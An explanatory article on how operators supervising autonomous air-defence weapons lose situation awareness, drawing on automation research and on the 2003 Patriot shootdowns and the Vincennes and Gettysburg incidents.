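# Loss of situation awareness when operators take over autonomous weapons

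## What it means to take over an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Many such weapons have a human operator who watches the weapon and steps in if something goes wrong. The operator has little to do for long stretches, and people in this position gradually lose track of what is happening and get out of practice at the task. When something does go wrong, perhaps after hours of quiet, they have seconds or minutes to work out the problem and act.

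Researchers have studied this problem for decades in industrial plants, aircraft and cars, but they have run very few experiments on autonomous weapons, so most conclusions about weapons are inferences from other machines. Engineers tend to say "automation" for machines that behave predictably and "autonomy" for machines that are less predictable, and most of the available research concerns automation. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) notes that the person at the controls cannot always see the difference and may run into very similar problems with both. It is therefore reasonable to borrow explanations from other fields, but less so to borrow their figures for how long someone needs to recover, which presumably depend on the machine and the situation.

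### Approving a shot and vetoing one

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (January 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention ...". Selecting means picking out an individual target or a specific group of targets, and engaging means attacking. The definition depends on what the operator still has to do, not on how sophisticated the software is, so a fairly old weapon can qualify. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars without help in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts it as arguably autonomous. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days.

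Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", or designed to let an operator intervene and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon, in the department's terms, attacks only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses the more familiar phrases human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons and human "on the loop" for operator-supervised ones.

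The practical difference between in-the-loop and on-the-loop control is what happens when the operator does nothing. Under in-the-loop control, the weapon fires only if a person approves the engagement, so a distracted operator leaves the target alone and may leave the defended site exposed. Under on-the-loop (or supervisory) control, the weapon fires unless a person stops it, so a distracted operator lets the shot go ahead. An operator who approves shots is prompted when a decision is due, but a supervisor may have to notice without a prompt that there is anything to decide, and the missile may already be in the air by then.

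The official categories fit this distinction only roughly. A semi-autonomous weapon may still control when it fires, if an operator has selected the target. A "fire and forget" missile homes in on its own after launch, so the operator's approval can be out of date by the time it arrives. The same equipment can also run under either arrangement. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a separate mode for each. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to Just Security, its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack each target. An operator's task therefore depends on how the unit has set up the weapon that day as well as on what the weapon can do.

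### Kinds of takeover

A takeover is any intervention in which a person stops, redirects or replaces the automation during its task. The possible interventions depend on how far the attack has got. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an attack as a sequence of steps, which soldiers call the "kill chain": the system finds an object, tracks it, identifies it, ranks it against other targets, times the shot and guides the weapon in. In air defence, a person could break into that sequence in at least five ways:

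- Holding fire stops launches that have not happened yet. The operator needs only a reason for doubt, and can hold fire against everything on the screen without knowing which target the system has got wrong.
- Aborting a missile in flight means ordering it to break off or destroy itself. The operator has to know which missile is chasing which object, that the object is the wrong one, and whether enough flight time remains for the order to work.
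- Changing mode, for instance from automatic firing to firing on approval, takes mode awareness, which means knowing which mode the system is in and what it will do next in that mode. The operator also needs to know whether the change affects attacks already under way.
- Correcting a target's classification, say from hostile missile to friendly aircraft, takes evidence about that one object, and the evidence has to be better than whatever produced the wrong label.
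- Aiming and steering by hand, on weapons that allow it, demands the most. The operator has to know where the target is and how it is moving, and how the weapon responds to the controls, and has to keep all of this up to date while steering.

The list's estimates of how much knowledge each action needs come from reasoning about the task, not from measurement. Stopping is also less simple than the first two entries imply. Pressing the button takes no skill, but if the object on the screen is an incoming missile, holding fire may kill the people the weapon was there to protect. Doubt alone is enough reason to stop when nothing threatens the site, but under attack the operator has to be fairly sure that the system is wrong, which takes nearly as much knowledge as correcting the classification.

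### Situation awareness on one screen

This kind of knowledge is usually called situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

Suppose an air-defence operator's screen shows an aircraft 40 kilometres away, flying towards the battery at 250 metres per second. It is losing height and has not answered the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The system has labelled it hostile and will fire when it comes within 25 kilometres.

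At the first level of situation awareness, the operator has noticed the symbol, the speed, the falling altitude, the missing reply and the label. An operator who is looking at another part of the screen has not reached this level.

The second level is harder. A silent, descending aircraft may be about to attack, or it may be a friendly jet with a broken radio returning to land. Even an operator who reads every number correctly can't tell which it is without combining the symbol with facts that may be far from it on the display, such as where the nearest runway is and which flights are due back.

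At the third level, the operator predicts what will happen next. The aircraft will cover the 15 kilometres to the firing line in 60 seconds. A jet coming in to land should slow down and turn towards the runway, perhaps within that minute, while an attacker will probably keep coming. The operator now knows what to watch for and how long it is safe to wait. The operator also has to predict what the weapon will do. An operator who has judged the aircraft correctly but forgotten that the system is in automatic mode will not expect the launch.

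This operator could hold fire with only perception, the first level of situation awareness, and a suspicion that something is wrong. Correcting the label would require comprehension, the second level, and aborting a missile in time would require projection, the third. For a remote operator, all three levels depend on the display because, as Puscas points out, the operator perceives the scene only through the interface.

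### Out of the loop

People who have been monitoring automation are less able to notice its failures and take over from it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The term can be confused with "human out of the loop", which the Congressional Research Service uses for weapons that need no operator once activated.

In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the loop metaphor, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) help separate the two senses by distinguishing control loops from information loops. In a control loop, sensors send information to a controller, who sends instructions back to the machine. An information loop only keeps a person informed, as when a colleague promises to keep someone "in the loop". Wilson and colleagues read Endsley and Kiris's 1995 work on out-of-the-loop performance as mainly about the information loop. An operator with a working stop button can therefore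 be on the loop in the military sense but out of the loop in the psychological sense if they don't realize it is time to press the button.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is an early and influential account of how operators get into this state. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her five-page paper is mostly argument, supported by a few observations, but people often cite all of it as though it were a finding.

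Bainbridge's argument starts with the designer, who thinks of operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary set, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. The operator also has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cites no survey of designers, but this description hardly needs one, because somebody still has to do the necessary tasks that a designer cannot automate. By inference, these remaining tasks in air defence would include handling unusual cases such as the friendly jet with a broken radio.

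Taking over a plant by hand requires manual skill. Bainbridge draws on earlier studies that compared experienced and inexperienced operators as they moved a process from one level to another. The experienced operators made very few adjustments and the process settled quickly, while under the novices it swung back and forth around the target. Bainbridge then states that physical skills fade without use, particularly the feel for how far to move a control and when, but she cites no study for this. From the observed gap and the claimed fading, she infers that an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may now perform like a novice.

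The consequences she draws are also inferences, but they are easy to follow. An operator who is out of practice acts, waits for the result and then cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy action. Correcting that action adds more work, at a time when the process is already going wrong and needs a more skilled operator than usual. For weapons, this part of the argument applies mainly to aiming and steering by hand, because pressing a hold-fire button doesn't require fine manual control.

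Every takeover depends to some degree on the operator's knowledge. According to Bainbridge, people retrieve what they know efficiently only if they use it often. She supports this by appealing to the reader's own memory of a long-neglected school subject. She adds that working knowledge of a plant develops only through use and feedback, so people will not retain classroom teaching without practice. Writing in 1983, she infers from this a problem for the next generation of operators. The first people to monitor automated plants had run them by hand, and relied on skills that their successors would never have a chance to acquire. The equivalent in air defence would be an operator who has to recall how the system treats an aircraft with a dead radio, perhaps for the first time since training.

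Even an operator with fresh skills and a good memory has to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge calls this running picture "working storage", and it resembles Endsley's second and third levels. It consists of predictions and decisions that the operator has already worked out from the raw readings and will need later. It takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, though she gives no source for this and does not say how many did so. She infers that an operator who has to act quickly after a takeover will act on minimal information.

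This may be the most important step for weapons, because it applies to every takeover based on more than a vague doubt, and because even a superbly trained operator has to catch up after not following events. However, the estimate of 15 to 30 minutes is for plants with many linked variables, not for radar screens. An operator might grasp a radar picture with one aircraft in seconds but need much longer for a crowded one.

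Bainbridge thought operators could not pay close enough attention throughout to avoid having to catch up. From Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, she concluded that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and someone has to notice when the alarm itself is broken. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control, and the operator takes over late as well as unprepared.

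Bainbridge concludes, by reasoning alone, that a person monitoring the machine has "an impossible task". If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person and can weigh more factors by more exact criteria. Nobody can then check in real time that the computer is following its rules, so an operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designers used a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

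That conclusion holds best when the person and the computer have the same information. An air-defence operator who has only the system's own tracks to go on is in roughly the position Bainbridge describes. An operator who has just taken a call from an airbase about a returning jet can catch the error without checking the computer's calculations. But the call helps only if the operator can match it to the right symbol on the screen before the missile arrives, which again requires having followed the situation as it developed.

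Bainbridge allows that frequent alarms would keep operators in practice, because they would have to think about the process and control it in their normal work. Reliable automation removes that practice, so she suggests that the systems that least often need human intervention may need the greatest investment in operator training. An operator of a weapon that almost never misidentifies a target could go through an entire posting without a real reason to stop it.

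## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and other air-defence errors

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within a fortnight, killing three airmen. The crews had reason to intervene both times, but the missiles were still launched. The investigators knew how each case had ended when they judged what the crews should have noticed, so their findings are weaker evidence than an experiment would be. But the crews were supervising a real weapon in wartime, and little other evidence on takeovers is as directly relevant.

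### Patriot's two modes

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. In both, the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it, and the crew can add outside information. The operator has to approve the shot in semi-automatic mode ("in the loop") and can veto it in automatic mode ("on the loop"). Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) call these two arrangements management by consent and management by exception, respectively. In both modes, the crew can still abort the missile in flight.

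The crew also sets each launcher to "ready" or "standby". A battery in automatic mode cannot fire while all its launchers are on standby.

Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that the crew can stop an engagement but has few ways to influence how the computer conducts it. He traces this to Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. An engineer at one of the main contractors told him that the mode's control logic came from that system. Little at that altitude could be mistaken for a warhead, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot was an acceptable risk. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the logic was too "brittle" for this, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The Army originally advised crews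 not to use automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles. Intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many fast steps for a person to approve each one. Crews told stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot did not shoot any down, and the Army ended the war confident in the automatic mode. Hawley warned about it in an unpublished 1992 paper, which he says had no effect.

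### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of two Royal Air Force jets returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the British inquiry, puts the shootdown at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet.

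The Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also had no data link to show them what was flying in the wider area. The British inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery had no direct link to headquarters, not that the weapon was choosing its own targets.

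As the Tornado descended, its flight path matched the computer's profile for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The profile was very broad because it covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought it should have covered only those that Iraq was known to have.

The battery then sent a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) query, but the Tornado did not answer. Its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know that their aircraft was failing to respond. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The inquiry concluded that this omission made the accident more likely.

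The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, which the rules of engagement allowed in self-defence, and both airmen died instantly. The inquiry judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. But the crew believed that a missile was heading for their radar, so waiting would have seemed likely to get them killed. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

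The battery's operating mode is uncertain. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Hawley treats both shootdowns as products of automatic mode, and the MIT slides list them as "believed" to have happened in that mode. If Hawley is right, the crew had a minute to veto the shot. Otherwise, they had a minute to decide whether to approve it. In either mode, they would have needed a reason to doubt the label in order to stop the shot.

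### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby and leave the system in automatic mode. The computer would still make its fast calculations, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence of events, based on a summary released by Central Command. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front line also detected a missile and decided that it and the unit it was defending were under attack. Each report made operators at all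 three places more confident that the missile was real.

Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command centre, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only standby was keeping them from firing. The first available launcher fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the F/A-18s.

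In the Washington Post's account, the command centre instead ordered the launch of two missiles. Both versions could describe the same order, since getting ready and firing had become the same thing, but they differ on what the tactical director intended. Hawley's version explains more, and he studied the shootdowns for the Army. However, he was writing 14 years later and does not say which records he relied on.

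There was no Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false ballistic-missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the second battery's report may not have been independent confirmation, because one source of interference could have created a false track on both radars. The interceptor, a newer type called PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. It searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18.

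The released account gives no times for the order or the launch, so it is unclear how long anyone had to abort.

Hawley counts two fratricides in eleven Patriot engagements during the war. This matches Central Command's figures of nine Iraqi missiles destroyed and two coalition aircraft shot down, reported in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Ding counts three in twelve by including an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Two in eleven is the better figure for how often Patriots fired at the wrong target. Calculating the risk to a friendly aircraft flying past a battery would also require knowing how many aircraft the batteries tracked and did not fire on.

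### What the crews got wrong

Both shootdowns began with a wrong classification, but the errors differed. The Tornado was a real object with the wrong label, and someone who knew the flight schedule could have corrected the label by radio. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the Patriot crews had a track for a missile that did not exist. To correct that error, someone had to realize that the radar track was false, and a flight schedule would not have helped much.

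Misplaced trust is the most commonly cited cause. The British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) quotes a Patriot platoon leader who thought the simulated air battles in training were unrealistically crowded, so that "all it trains you to do is just react". The crew that shot down the Tornado did have some reason to trust the computer, though. The battery queried the aircraft and got no answer, as would have happened with an enemy missile. The computer's label, the flight path and the failed query were all consistent with a missile, and the crew had very little other information to check them against.

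The battery that shot down the Tornado had too little information from outside. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, the batteries and the command centre were in contact, but their communication spread the mistake. More communication helps only if it adds information that the radar does not already show.

The F/A-18 case is the only one in which lost mode awareness clearly played a part. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The commanders' precaution had made this mistake easier. It had turned an on-the-loop weapon into a sort of in-the-loop one, but the word that now released the missiles was the ordinary military word for getting prepared.

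The evidence that boredom was to blame is weaker. When Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked for help after the shootdowns, he described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley interprets the minute of panic as the crew scrambling to recover their situation awareness. That is plausible, but nobody measured how alert the crews were, and in both cases they noticed the symbol in time to act on it. In Endsley's terms, they had the first level of situation awareness but not the second, because they did not understand what the symbol meant. The tactical director also lacked the third, because he did not foresee what his own weapons would do.

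### The reprimand and what changed

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the F/A-18 engagement. The board thought there was enough evidence after the launch to justify aborting the missile. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias. In his view, the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, in units where commanders encouraged it and most people overestimated the system's reliability. The tactical director was apparently never reprimanded. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted".

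Hawley has the better of this argument, I think most readers would agree, once they consider what aborting required.

To abort the missile in time, the tactical director would have had to recover from the surprise of a launch he had not meant to order, then reject a track that two batteries and his own command centre had confirmed. If these demands mean that a reasonable officer would not have aborted the missile, the ability to abort was a weak safeguard.

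After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get authorization, so Patriot was effectively out of the war, but there were no more missiles to intercept. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017. The British recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and changing the Tornado's equipment so that any failure would set off a cockpit warning.

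The Army later increased oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system is not always right. He is less impressed by the rest, since training did not get much longer and crews still moved on before they became proficient. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

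Hawley thinks people are very bad at supervisory control. Like Bainbridge, he doubts that they can stay vigilant when nothing happens, and he adds that they struggle to maintain the broad situation awareness needed to intervene well. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex system reliably. US policy has long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley says that nobody has clearly defined it and that in practice it can mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He considers an automated weapon with a badly trained crew to be effectively fully automated. He still supports automatic operation against large salvos of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm people trying to approve each shot.

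This is an expert's judgement, based on long experience and on research in other fields, and two shootdowns alone cannot establish it. The strongest point in its favour is that Hawley made the argument before the shootdowns happened. He recalls a member of the Army's investigating team telling him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

### Crews or software

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, looks for the cause much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Under the waterfall model, the military writes its requirements first, and the contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in order. Its future operators have little say until near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

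Ding gives good evidence that the Army knew about some of Patriot's problems. Problems with its identification friend or foe (IFF) system had appeared in training exercises, and in 2005 a Defense Science Board task force was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed them. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time and information with which to overrule the computer.

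Hawley agrees with much of this. He also criticizes the "irreversible waterfall", and Ding quotes him in support. They differ mainly on how much a better crew could have done with the existing software.

Ding's account fits the Tornado shootdown well. A narrower missile profile might have kept the system from mislabelling the aircraft, leaving the crew nothing to overrule. But the British inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have helped the crew recognize the aircraft as friendly. They lacked that picture because their equipment was still in transit, a problem that neither better software nor more training would have solved.

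The F/A-18 shootdown is a harder case for Ding's argument. He accepts that the ghost tracks were relatively unpredictable. The standby procedure was also less than two weeks old, so no operator could have tested it while engineers were designing the system. The crew might have seen the danger in the word "ready" if they had thoroughly understood automatic mode, or if their screens had been designed to warn them that a launcher would fire as soon as it left standby.

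Faster feedback from users might have produced such a warning in time. Ding's example is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that fixed a flight-planning program within 12 hours, with users' help, during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. He acknowledges that this was a single mission. It also involved scheduling aircraft, and a hurried change to software that fires missiles could create new dangers.

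### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The Navy's Aegis system allows a rough comparison. Like Patriot, it can automate the work from tracking a target to firing at it, but a different service operates it. Hawley counts aircraft carrier flight decks among the "high-reliability organizations" that do dangerous, unpredictable work with few accidents, and says that Patriot units do not qualify. If crews and their habits matter most, the Navy's tradition might help it do better with Aegis. Ding's theory gives less reason to expect that, because Aegis, like Patriot, came out of a waterfall process.

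On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

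The official explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to that expectation. Ding prefers later explanations that blame too much information and poor displays. The screens showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for displaying whether an aircraft was rising or falling.

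The crew may have been looking at data for the wrong aircraft. In one reconstruction, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, which another American ship had assigned to it. The computer then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. When the Vincennes crew asked about 4474, they would have received accurate information about a different plane, which was descending. This account is unproven, but it shows how an operator could read a number correctly and still misunderstand the situation.

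The crew also could not count on the airliner to correct their mistake. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, its pilot probably never heard the ships' radio warnings, and if he had, he might not have known they were meant for him.

The people who decided to fire on Flight 655 had been busy with the encounter throughout, so long idle monitoring cannot explain their mistake. Requiring a person to approve each shot would not have prevented it, since a person approved this one.

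### The USS Gettysburg

The crew of another Aegis cruiser made a similar error 36 years later. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken them for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The first jet's two crew members ejected before a missile hit it, and a second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

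According to Air Force Times (2025), Navy investigators concluded that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that the team in the ship's combat information centre could not help him regain it. Sailors there believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. They also had a "false belief" that the IFF equipment and Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share positions, were working properly.

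Both had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was down. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A missing IFF reply does not help identify an aircraft if the equipment that should receive it is broken. The sailors needed to know the state of their instruments as well as what was in the sky, much as the tactical director in 2003 needed to know the state of his launchers.

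Investigators found that sailors across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They blamed a lack of "forceful backup", which means subordinates and colleagues speaking up to stop a mistake. That finding deserves some of the caution that Hawley urged about the 2003 reprimand, because the information was scattered among people on different ships and investigators could put it together at leisure.

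One part of the record, the delay in ordering a halt, is harder to put down to hindsight. At 11.25 p.m. Greenwich time, the people under attack radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. Gettysburg had fired both missiles by 11.26, so an order would have had to come within about a minute of the call to prevent the second shot.

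The Navy attributes the accident mostly to the crew. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, weak backup and poor cohesion, but omits the faulty equipment. This explanation has some merit, because Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and better-trained sailors might have caught the error. But according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Working software might have prevented the error, and a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. The service has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

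These incidents don't show whether Aegis is safer than Patriot. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, with one night of mistaken shots by the Navy. That record can't be compared directly with two mistakes in eleven Patriot engagements, because the 200 counts enemy attacks rather than the times the ships fired. A fair comparison would need the number of times Aegis ships fired and how often a person stopped them from firing at the wrong target.

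## How passive monitoring weakens situation awareness

Investigators concluded that the Patriot and Aegis crews had misunderstood what was on their screens. But nobody had measured the crews' awareness before they fired, so accident records can't show when the misunderstanding began or how much of it came from monitoring a machine. Researchers can measure the effect of monitoring in experiments by comparing what people know when they do a task by hand with what they know when they watch a machine do it.

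Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, attributes the loss of situation awareness to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and reduced mental engagement. These take away different parts of an operator's knowledge. The experiments below involved ships, control rooms and computer tasks but no weapons, so any conclusions about air defence are inferences.

### Attention on a quiet watch

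Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a monitor's job as scanning displays and intervening only if something goes wrong. People are bad at doing this for long periods. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) reports that vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes, similar to the half-hour Bainbridge cited from Mackworth's experiments.

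Passive monitoring weakens perception first. The operator misses a change or notices it late, and then uses an outdated picture to interpret the situation and predict what will happen next. In the earlier example of the silent, descending aircraft, an inattentive operator might not see it begin to lose height. An alarm could draw the operator's eyes back to the symbol, but it would not show the previous five minutes of the flight.

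Operators with almost nothing to do can also be overloaded by how much they have to watch. Kaber and Endsley point out that automation takes over the actions but often leaves the person with many indicators to check. An operator may therefore miss an event because of overload rather than boredom, and an investigator would struggle to tell which was the cause.

Making frequent decisions may not keep operators aware of the situation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses "approval fatigue", in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The paper's argument is based on other people's research, and a request to launch a missile is rarer and more alarming than a request to edit a file. But an operator approving shots against a hundred cheap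 drones might lose attention in a similar way.

Lost vigilance probably matters less when the event is easy to notice. Mackworth's participants were looking for small, infrequent signals, whereas an air-defence system can sound an alarm when it detects a missile. Both Patriot crews in 2003 noticed the symbol in time to act. Inattention more plausibly explains why an operator would miss something gradual, such as an aircraft drifting off its expected route or a data link that has stopped updating.

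### Trust and checking

Even an attentive operator may stop checking a machine that is usually right. Researchers call this complacency. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. The automatic warning that should have alerted them failed, and Kaber and Endsley say the crew had relied on it instead of checking for themselves.

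It is hard to tell from a crash what a crew would otherwise have checked. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulation that recorded what participants checked as they supervised a space capsule's life-support system. When a part failed, an automated aid named the fault, and participants could compare its diagnosis with tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. The display hid each of these until the participant clicked on it, then showed it for 10 seconds. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify, so the researchers could see who had looked at enough evidence.

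Manzey and colleagues summarize two earlier experiments in which an automated aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. In one, 21 per cent of participants followed it, and in the other 75 per cent did. Most of those who followed it had skipped at least some of the readings that would have exposed the mistake. The tendency to skip readings was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail during training.

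More checking would not have saved everyone. From their own second experiment, Manzey and colleagues conclude that people can follow wrong advice in three ways:

- They may not look at all the relevant readings, which is a failure of perception.
- They may look at a contradictory reading without taking it in. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing", and it falls somewhere between perception and comprehension, because the number was in front of the person but never became part of their understanding.
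- They may take in the contradiction and decide to believe the aid anyway. Here perception is intact, and the mistake is in judging what the evidence means.

Pilots in a flight-simulation experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues also describe, had a similar problem. An aid told them whether ice was forming on the wing or the tail. When the aid was wrong, pilots tended to follow it even though the aircraft's motion contradicted it. This tendency was stronger when the aid also recommended what to do.

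Checking an automated aid less often is sometimes reasonable. If its diagnoses are right 99 times in 100, someone with other work to do would waste a lot of time verifying every one. The case for checking less is weaker for a weapon, where one unchecked error can kill a friendly crew, but the operator may not have time to check everything during an attack.

People also sometimes check more under heavy automation. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues that used an earlier version of the space-capsule task, one aid made repairs unless the participant vetoed them. Participants with this aid spent more time verifying its diagnoses than participants whose aid only gave advice, and they did better when the automation failed completely. This is encouraging because a veto arrangement is essentially on-the-loop control. However, Manzey and colleagues caution that the groups worked under different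 time pressure, because the veto aid gave participants a fixed interval to decide, and that practice also affected the results.

The Patriot crew's mistake in shooting down the Tornado is not a clear case of complacency, because the crew checked the computer's label and the unanswered IFF query was consistent with it.

### Watching a decision instead of making it

An operator who is alert, looks at every reading and has no particular trust in the machine may still understand less than someone doing the task by hand. For example, the operator can read the label "hostile" and agree with it without connecting the aircraft's height and speed with the flight schedule. Researchers describe this as a shift from active to passive processing.

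The experiment most closely associated with this idea is the one that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. The researchers compared five levels of control:

- The participant decided without help.
- The system made recommendations and the participant chose.
- The system chose, but acted only if the participant consented.
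- The system chose and acted unless the participant vetoed it.
- The system did everything, with no part for the participant.

The consent and veto conditions are small-scale versions of in-the-loop and on-the-loop control. When the expert system failed, participants had to carry on by themselves.

After the failure, participants who had been working under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually throughout. Low situation awareness was associated with slow decisions, and participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. The loss was in comprehension, the second of Endsley's levels. Participants could still perceive and report the basic facts but were worse at explaining what those facts meant for the task.

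Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing was the most likely cause. The difference between the levels of situation awareness is good evidence for this, because if participants had just stopped looking, they should have done worse on the basic facts too.

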